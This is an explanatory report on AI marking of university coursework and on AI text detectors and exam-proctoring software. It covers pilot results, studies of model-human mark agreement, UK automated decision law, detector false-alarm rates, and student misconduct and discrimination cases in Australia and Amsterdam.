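Jisc, a non-profit that supports British universities and colleges with digital technology, started a year-long pilot of AI marking in 2025. Staff and students from 38 institutions used Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, three products made for education, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Another strand of the pilot used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some institutions used AI in live marking, while others tried it on old submissions, according to Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025). Jisc imposed few rules but required human oversight wherever AI marked students' work or gave feedback on it.

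Human review of AI marking has proved harder than it sounds. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences educators who should be reviewing it critically. It also warns that educators could end up only glancing at the essay and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc attributes this to educators' expectations rather than to laziness. The institutions were using AI to reduce workload, so educators expected to be able to trust it to some extent. If every review took a lot of effort, they could reasonably ask why they were using AI at all.

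Jisc gathered these insights from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations. They show that participants ran into the problem, but not how many educators clicked through or how many wrong marks they missed. The experiment with Greek teachers is better evidence that a suggested mark influences people.

Tom Moule, a senior AI specialist at Jisc, also doubts that time savings are the main benefit. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), he suggests that AI may let academics "do more with the same" by giving richer and faster feedback. That would help students but would not reduce academics' workload.

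As a solution, Jisc proposes that educators read the work and make notes before they see the AI's feedback. They then comment on the AI's draft, and the AI uses the notes and comments to write a second draft. The educator concentrates on the work's overall quality, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. But notes commit an educator less firmly than a mark does. A lecturer who has written "good evidence, thin conclusion" could still lower their intended mark from 68 to 62 after seeing the AI's assessment, so it would be safer to write down the mark beforehand as well.

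### What a review costs in time

Suppose a lecturer has 200 essays of 2,000 words and normally spends 20 minutes on each. Reading takes 8 minutes at 250 words a minute, deciding on the mark takes 5 and writing feedback takes 7. The whole job takes 66.7 hours. If an AI proposes the marks and feedback, the saving depends on how long the lecturer spends reviewing each essay. Participants in the Jisc pilot also mentioned the effort of setting up and learning the tools, so the last column deducts 8 hours for this:

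| Review per essay | Total review time | Time saved | Time saved after set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10 hours | 56.7 hours | 48.7 hours |
| 10 minutes | 33.3 hours | 33.3 hours | 25.3 hours |
| 18 minutes | 60 hours | 6.7 hours | −1.3 hours |

In general, with *N* essays, *m* minutes to mark one by hand, *r* minutes to review one and *s* minutes of set-up:

Time saved = N × (m − r) − s

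Here, the lecturer loses time if a review takes longer than 17.6 minutes.

The lecturer can read only 750 of the 2,000 words in 3 minutes, so most of the saving comes from not reading the essays. A lecturer who has 10 minutes can read the whole essay but has only 2 minutes left to judge it and check the feedback. AI can take over only the 7 minutes of writing without cutting into reading or judging. This limits the saving to 23.3 hours before set-up, or less if the lecturer checks the AI's writing.

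Some universities report much larger savings. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* mentions that earlier pilot work reduced marking time by about 60%, with staff approving every mark. In the example, this would leave 8 minutes per essay, just enough to read it. However, Queen Mary's engineering school developed the tool, and a lecturer can probably check a calculation faster than an essay. A pilot of the tool used "shadow marking", in which AI and staff assessed the same anonymised work at the same time. That is a good way to compare their marks, but it provides little evidence of how carefully staff will check the AI's marks once the AI marks first.

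### How often AI chose a different degree class

A short review would be less worrying if the AI were nearly always right. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three universities, which staff had already marked in the normal way. They tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's most accurate prompt on the other 608. They also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

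British universities mark out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A first starts at 70, an upper second at 60, a lower second at 50 and a third at 40. The table shows how often the combined AI mark fell in the same class as the official one, and how many of 200 essays would be in a different class at that rate:

| University | Same class | Average difference in marks | Different class, out of 200 |
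|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 74 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 94 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 130 |

Not all of these differences are AI errors. If one marker gives an essay 69 and another gives it 71, they put it in different degree classes even though their marks are only two points apart. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers couldn't measure how often a second lecturer would have disagreed. In earlier studies they cite, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. At Cambridge, the best single model's ranking of the essays had a correlation of 0.67 with the official ranking, which is within that range. The best single models at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43) fell just below it.

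The clearest failure was that all three models gave middling marks to almost everything. When the lecturers' marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the combined AI mark was 11.9 points too low for first-class work and 11.6 points too high for work below 50.

Some of this would also happen between two human markers. Suppose marks average 64, and two lecturers' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. Essays that the first lecturer gives 75 will get an average of 64 + 0.6 × 11 = 70.6 from the second, because the first marked some of them generously. But that explains a gap of only about 4 points, and the AI's was almost 12.

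This makes a quick review especially risky. A lecturer short of time might look closely at only the very high and very low AI marks, and so miss many of the worst errors, in which the AI gives a first-class or failing essay an unremarkable 62.

Checking one AI's mark with another AI doesn't help much. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the lecturers. Running the same model again would not usually correct a wrong mark either. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) reports that some participants noticed slight changes in a tool's output between runs. But in the Cambridge-led study, which set the models to be as repeatable as possible, the degree class stayed the same over five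 runs for 87% to 99% of assignments, depending on the model.

Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks in the middle improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Giving them the full mark scheme also improved none of them and made Gemini clearly worse. Participants in the Jisc pilot, by contrast, had the impression that clearly written criteria made their tools more accurate. They may have been right about their own tools, or about the feedback more than the marks, but the study of the models measured the effect on marks directly.

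The models also gave higher marks to essays with more complex sentences, although sentence complexity had no detectable relationship to the lecturers' marks. A reviewer therefore has to be wary of high marks for polished writing as well as middling marks.

AI models that mark well at one university may not do so at another. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, the researchers suspected that the models did better at Cambridge because marks there varied less. In their full analysis in October, they found that the mix of grades explained only 0.4 points of the 3.1-point difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The direction of the error also varies between studies. All three models in this research marked too low on average, whereas Times Higher Education reported that ChatGPT marked bioscience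 essays too high.

Results for school essays are more favourable to AI. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on English essays that two examiners had both marked. The models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other. The test covered only eight questions, and GCSE students are about 16, so it doesn't show how well these models would mark a dissertation. But unlike the Cambridge-led study, it included a second human mark, and it suggests that disagreement between examiners may account for a good part of the mismatches in the table.

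### Ways to save time without a token review

The safest way to save time is to use AI to write up the feedback. *Feedback with AI*, a guide for staff at Sheffield Hallam University, tells lecturers that deciding grades "stays with you". The lecturer marks the work and jots down notes such as "weak intro", the AI turns them into clear comments, and the lecturer edits the result. If notes take 1 minute and editing takes 2, each essay in the example takes 16 minutes (8 + 5 + 1 + 2), which saves 13.3 hours in total. This is less than a quarter of what the 3-minute review seems to save, but an error by the AI can no longer change a mark. Jisc's November report on the pilot also found AI most useful for limited tasks such as expanding educators' notes, according to Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026).

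Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, looks for similarities with work the lecturer has already commented on and suggests the same comment. It does not use a language model. If 200 students make the same 30 mistakes in a calculation, the lecturer can think about each mistake once and then only has to confirm that the comment fits. Essays are less repetitive, so Graide probably saves less work on them.

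Marking in parallel with AI, as ETS does, saves time only if a second person would otherwise have marked the work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the Cambridge-led project, lists parallel marking among the ways universities could use AI. But the models' middling marks would cause many unnecessary reviews. If a difference of 10 points triggered a review, a lecturer who correctly gave an essay 75 would often have to justify the mark because the AI gave it 63. The university could instead flag only unusual differences. If the AI normally gives about 63 to essays that lecturers mark at 75, a 63 needs no review, but a 50 might.

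Universities can also avoid using AI for marks that count towards a grade. Jisc recommends starting with formative assessment, which helps students improve and usually doesn't affect their grade. Jisc wants human oversight there too, because bad feedback can still mislead a student. The London School of Economics allows AI-assisted marking more widely but excluded dissertations on taught programmes from its pilot year (Gordon and Walker, 2025, *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback*).

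### UK law since February 2026

Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* reports that the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. The new Articles 22A to 22D generally allow solely automated decisions with significant effects if the organisation provides safeguards. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

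Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as data about a student's health. The safeguards in Article 22C require the university to tell students about a solely automated decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

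The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The guidance was apparently still not final in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO's draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), calls for more than a simple sign-off. The reviewer should assess the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. They should also be able to influence the decision and have the authority to change it. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks are not enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. The ICO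 gives awarding grades as an example of something that may significantly affect a person. One essay may matter little to most students but push a few into another degree class. If a university can't reliably tell in advance which students those will be, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone.

The draft sets no minimum time for a review, but the three in the example would differ in whether the lecturer was meaningfully involved. A lecturer who spends 3 minutes on a 2,000-word essay has the authority to change the mark but hasn't read most of the work, so they probably couldn't take the relevant data into account. The mark would probably be a solely automated decision. A 10-minute review could be enough. The lecturer has a good case if they read the essay, form an opinion and then compare it with the AI's mark, but not if they spend the time correcting the AI's grammar. An 18-minute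 review should easily be enough if the lecturer uses it to assess the work. If a university gave borderline essays 18 minutes and all the others 3, it couldn't count the lecturer as meaningfully involved in every mark.

UK law now allows automated marking with safeguards, so the 3-minute review would not necessarily be illegal. The university would break the law if it treated the review as meaningful and therefore denied students those safeguards. If it provided them and 30 of the 200 students had a lecturer mark their essay from scratch, this would take another 10 hours, bringing the total to 20 hours plus set-up, still far below 66.7 hours. However, this corrects marks only for students who complain, and a student whose first-class essay got 62 may not complain because they believe the mark.

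### Academic judgement and complaints

Students in England and Wales can take an unresolved complaint about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from reviewing academic judgement, which the OIA defines as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". Courts take a similar view, because an adjudicator or judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether an essay deserves 62 or 68. They can still examine the facts and whether the university followed a fair procedure.

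Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), on the higher education news site Wonkhe, that AI marking could weaken the protection of academic judgement from student challenge. That protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students cannot dispute the view itself, but they can dispute whether anyone formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. In Dickinson's opinion, a lecturer who saves time by not thinking the mark through again has not exercised academic judgement.

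That interpretation of the rules probably goes too far if it means that seeing the AI's mark first is enough to lose the protection. Universities commonly have a second academic check marks after seeing the first marker's, and the second academic still exercises judgement. But in those cases the first marker is also an expert. If an AI produces the first mark, the lecturer's review is the only academic judgement, and a 3-minute review is weak evidence that the lecturer exercised any. Even if the complaint succeeded, the OIA could not choose the right mark, so the obvious remedy would be for an academic to mark the essay properly.

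Students usually cannot challenge a lecturer's opinion of an essay marked by hand. Under the new data protection rules, however, they have a legal right to contest a mark that an AI effectively set and to have a human intervene. A university that relies on token human reviews of AI marking could therefore face more challenges to its marks than one that uses no AI.

Wonkhe reports that the OIA has already dealt with a complaint from an MBA student who claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA considered it reasonable to trust the marker's account of the marking over an AI detector's result. This was sensible, since a detector can at most suggest whether AI wrote the comments, and a lecturer may decide on a mark before having AI write them.

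Where AI is an official part of the marking, lecturers who explain a mark will have to say what they did and what the software did. After 200 essays, few will remember how they arrived at a particular mark. If the marking software recorded the lecturer's own mark before revealing the AI's, the university would have evidence that an expert had formed a view. It could also see how often lecturers changed their marks afterwards, and have a colleague re-mark a sample of those essays to check whether the changes were improvements.

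## Accusations of cheating based on AI detectors and exam-monitoring software

A lecturer who doubts a mark given by AI can reread the essay and regrade it. Rereading helps much less when software suggests that AI wrote the essay, because the text does not show who wrote it. Some students at the Australian Catholic University spent months defending themselves against this suspicion. In Amsterdam, anti-cheating software repeatedly failed to detect a student's face during online exams. When she complained of discrimination, a human rights body required her university to produce evidence.

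### What a detector's score gives the student to answer

An AI text detector looks for patterns more typical of machine writing than of human writing. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detector GPTZero checks how predictable a text's wording is and whether some parts are much more predictable than others. Its competitor Pangram uses a trained neural network instead. Detectors usually give a label such as "human", "AI" or "mixed", with a probability or level of confidence. Some also give the share of the text they attribute to AI. A figure of 84% then means that 84% of the essay looks machine-written, but a reader can easily mistake it for an 84% chance that the student cheated.

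A plagiarism report shows the student's passage beside the source it resembles. The student can reply that they cited the source, that the phrase is common, or that the other author copied from them, and a reviewer can check each answer. AI detectors cannot cite evidence of this kind, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so a reviewer has nothing to compare their output with, even when the detector highlights suspicious sentences.

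Knowing how the detector works would not help an accused student much either. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores. A student who learned this could check their essay for these features, but that would not help show who wrote it.

### How many accused students are innocent

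Suppose 1,000 students each submit a script, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector flags 90 of those 100. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 scripts that students wrote themselves. If the university accuses every student it flags, 9 of the 99 accused are innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag 45 honest students, a third of the 135 accused.

In general, if *a* is the share of scripts that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of accused students who are innocent is:

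(1 − a) × f ÷ [(1 − a) × f + a × d]

A low false-alarm rate offers less protection where few students cheat. If AI wrote only 20 of 1,000 scripts, a detector that caught 90% of them and had a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 18 AI-written scripts and about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of the accused students would be innocent.

The assumption that AI wrote a tenth of the scripts may be realistic. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites figures from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. Turnitin attributed more than 80% of the text to AI in 10% of the Australian submissions it processed between October 2025 and April 2026. But this estimate includes the errors of Turnitin's own detector.

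An honest student who submits 30 essays to a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 26% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^30), if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles a machine's and never flag most others.

### False alarms in recent tests

Researchers can measure false alarms by running detectors on texts from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have had AI write them. Epoch AI used passages by well-known authors. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used abstracts from a leading scientific journal, and Karr and colleagues used abstracts from four academic fields. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*,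 used essays by applicants to an American master's programme. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested publicly available detectors on manuscripts by academics who are not native speakers of English.

| Study | Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% each |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
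| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% each |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays | GPTZero, confident "AI" labels only | 0.1–0.3% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays | Pangram, "AI" and "mixed" labels | 1.4–2.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Academic manuscripts | 13 public detectors | 0–100% |

The best commercial detectors have a much lower false-positive rate than the 1% in the example. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one in a hundred accused students would be innocent. However, a detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and few of these passages resemble an undergraduate's coursework.

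This advantage can disappear depending on which detector a university uses and how its staff interpret the labels. Pangram wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of the admissions essays "AI" in any year, but a university that also acted on "mixed" labels would have had many more false alarms. Each applicant submitted several essays, and in 2022 Pangram gave 11.9% of applicants at least one "AI" or "mixed" label. A lecturer who uses a free tool may get far worse results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

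### Non-native writers and AI editing

In 2023, researchers tested seven AI detectors on essays that Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL English test. The detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of these essays as AI-written but rarely flagged essays by native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Turnitin later reported that its own detector wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native writers only on texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends.

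Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is encouraging, but applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected, but did not compare native and non-native writers. Human editing alone changed the results, so these detectors evidently react to style as well as authorship. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% after editing, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

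For many non-native writers, a greater risk may come from using AI to improve their English. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%, although people had done all the research and written the original text. The model was allowed to do more than correct grammar, and some universities would forbid this kind of help. But the score cannot show whether a student broke the rules, because it is based on the wording, and the rules often depend on who did the thinking.

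Karr and colleagues also ran AI-written texts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the rewritten texts. A student who openly polishes their own essay with AI may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

New AI models can weaken a detector without anyone noticing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Missed cases also make each accusation less reliable. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 20 of the 100 AI-written scripts in the example, 9 of the 29 accused students are innocent, compared with 9 of 99 when it catches 90.

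### Misconduct cases at the Australian Catholic University

The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents cited in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the public broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". Broadley said that the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

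The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, at most 600 concerned anything else. If half of the confirmed breaches involved AI, ACU could then have confirmed at most about 1,200 breaches. Together with about 1,500 dismissals, that accounts for less than half of the referrals. Either the documents overstate the number of AI cases, as Broadley suggests, or many cases ended without a dismissal or a confirmed breach.

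The share of cases dismissed also differs from the share of students who were innocent. ACU may have dismissed some cases against students who had cheated because it lacked evidence, and upheld others against honest students who could not prove their innocence.

Students told the ABC that they learned of the accusation at the end of the semester, had little time to respond and then waited months for a decision. One nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her not getting a graduate job. In another case, the complaints team wrote that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed", citing the number of referrals and a shortage of staff.

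A report attributed 84% of a student paramedic's essay to AI. The student submitted dozens of pages of evidence and asked what other evidence the university had. ACU sent back the same essay without the highlighting. In other cases, integrity officers asked students for their handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. Broadley said the university no longer does this.

Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Perhaps officers asked students for evidence before deciding whether there was any besides the report. If so, students would still have gone through an investigation before the rule protected them from punishment.

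ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. The university had known of problems for more than a year, according to its internal documents. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, expressed regret for the effect on some students and said that ACU had made significant improvements.

ACU's officers could dismiss a case, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. They had much less epistemic access, since students said the staff they met knew "little" about their degrees. In the cases the ABC describes, the officers mainly asked for evidence, which left the accused students to check the score.

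The University of Melbourne's rules already say that Turnitin alone cannot substantiate misconduct. However, a tutor there told UMSU, the student union, that the university pays for only 30 minutes per essay. A tutor can hardly mark the essay, compare drafts and interview the student in that time.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint in Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black student, took online exams at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, an exam-monitoring program of the kind the EU AI Act lists as high-risk. The program checked the webcam image for a face before giving access to the questions. Pocornie repeatedly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", had to log in again during an exam, and sat with a lamp shining in her face. She suspected that the software worked less well for people with dark skin.

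Pocornie lost exam time because of software meant to prevent cheating, though nobody accused her of cheating. Any staff member who looked at the webcam image could have seen whether she was there. Instead, staff first dealt with the problem through her complaint, which they took seven months to start handling.

In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights allowed Pocornie to rely on more general evidence because she could not examine the software. This followed earlier judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. The institute explains in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) that two facts were enough to create a presumption of discrimination. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble, and academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on darker skin.

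The university now had ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated. Its existing evidence was too weak. It had relayed the supplier's assurance that an outside study had found no discrimination, but the study was not public and the institute could not check it. The university's own login data did not sufficiently compare Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) notes that the institute's rulings are not binding and that it cannot impose fines or award damages.

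In October 2023, the institute decided that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes its finding that she had no more problems than other students, and that hers had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. The institute did not rule out that Proctorio or similar software could discriminate in other situations.

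The institute did find that racial discrimination caused the university's seven-month delay in handling her complaint, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. The institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, since the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised to Pocornie and promised to review its complaint procedures and reconsider remote testing.

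Critics objected that the institute had examined only Pocornie's case. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, says that one of the university's own professors had written its statistical report. The group had analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination.

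One student's logins are too few to show whether the software works less well for dark-skinned students. Suppose it fails to find 2% of light-skinned faces and 6% of dark-skinned ones. A dark-skinned student who logs in eight times will most likely have no failures, and a light-skinned student may have two by bad luck. With 500 logins from each group, the expected totals are 10 failures for light-skinned students and 30 for dark-skinned students, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The institute could therefore reasonably conclude that Pocornie's own problems had other causes without settling whether the software puts dark-skinned students at a disadvantage.

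### Who should have to prove what

Pocornie could not inspect Proctorio, and the ACU students could not inspect Turnitin's detector. The institute therefore made the Amsterdam university explain what had happened in Pocornie's case. According to the ACU students, a detector score was enough for their university to make them prove their innocence. The institute's approach is fairer because the university chooses the software, holds the data and can demand information from the supplier.

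A university that uses a text detector could at least be required to state which version it used and how often that version makes mistakes on similar student work. The supplier's own claims should count for little if nobody else can check them. Universities would also need to keep good records, because detectors change quickly. On 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their tests, Pangram retired the version they had used. A student who appeals months after an accusation may therefore be unable to repeat the test.

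Only the student has the notes and drafts, so it is reasonable to ask for them. But it would be wrong to treat missing drafts as proof of cheating. If 15 of the 45 innocent students in the earlier example had written their essays in one sitting and saved only the final version, a school that did this would wrongly find all 15 guilty. Asking for search histories is worse, because they reveal a great deal about a student's private life and cannot prove that the student did not use AI on another device.

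In the British dispute over feedback on a dissertation, the adjudicator trusted the marker's account over a detector's result. A student's account deserves the same consideration.

### Evidence that does not depend on the score

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student has disclosed, and the student's explanation of the work. A revision history may show an argument developing over two weeks, or 2,000 finished words appearing at once. Text that appears all at once can have an innocent explanation, such as the student having written it in another program.

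An oral examination can test whether a student understands the essay. Suppose the university questions all 135 flagged students in the 5% example. If 5 of the 45 innocent students and 60 of the other 90 cannot explain their work, the share of innocent students among those still under suspicion falls from a third to 5 in 65, or about 8%. The university would also have to clear 30 students who cheated. Examiners should make allowances for students who are nervous or who speak English less well than they write it, since they may do badly. They should also question some students whose essays were not flagged, without knowing which students were, because an examiner who knows that a student was flagged may mistake hesitation for evidence of cheating.

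Earlier work that the student wrote under supervision is a useful comparison, although people improve, get help and write differently in an exam. An invented reference is better evidence because a reviewer can look for the cited article, and the student can produce it or explain the mistake. ACU counted AI-produced references among its confirmed breaches.

A reviewer's general impression of the style is much weaker evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had attributed to AI. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the one attributed to AI as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI. A lecturer who rereads a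 flagged essay and finds it "robotic" may therefore be repeating the detector's mistake.

A second detector provides less confirmation than one might expect. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If their errors had been unrelated, about 21% of the human-written abstracts would have been flagged by at least one detector. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the detectors often made mistakes on the same texts.

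### The case for keeping detectors as one signal

Without detectors, teachers would still suspect students of using AI, and their suspicions would probably be wrong more often. Isley and colleagues studied an admissions office that did not use a detector. Its officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether GPTZero attributed them to AI. An applicant who loses a place because of such a hunch never learns of it and cannot contest it, whereas a recorded detector score can at least be investigated.

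Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and then choose a detector that stays below that limit. In their tests, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. A university can calculate its limit from the share of accused students it would accept being innocent. If that share is at most 1 in 100, and AI wrote a tenth of the scripts, a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written scripts needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of human-written texts, and the university would have to check again when students start using new AI models.

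A detector is most useful for deciding where to look more closely. For example, a university could use one to find out which assignments attract the most AI-written work and redesign them, without accusing anyone. If it uses a score to start an inquiry into a student, staff should look for other evidence before writing to the student. Otherwise, an honest student may go through what Madeleine did, even if the university later clears them.

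Turnitin warns that its AI reports should not be the only basis for action against a student, and official advice mostly agrees. In England, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards to treat detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and to consider the risk of both false alarms and missed cases. It also warns that moderators who focus on finding AI use may have less time for other checks.

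Advice increasingly favours changing assessments over improving detection. *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI* (Booth, 2026) reports a warning from Ofqual's chief regulator that AI use is getting "harder and harder" to detect. *Unis need ‘systemic overhaul’ to deal with AI use* (Powell) reports that the education professor Jason Lodge, in a paper for Australia's university regulator, recommends shifting the focus from detecting cheating to detecting whether students have learned. The University of Sydney now allows AI in certain assessments, so it doesn't need to investigate AI use in them.

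Ofqual tells exam boards that they may have to remove or replace an assessment if nothing else works. Supervised exams make it much easier to know who did the work, but they cannot test everything that coursework does. Ofqual gives the example of a research task that loses part of its purpose if students have no internet access.
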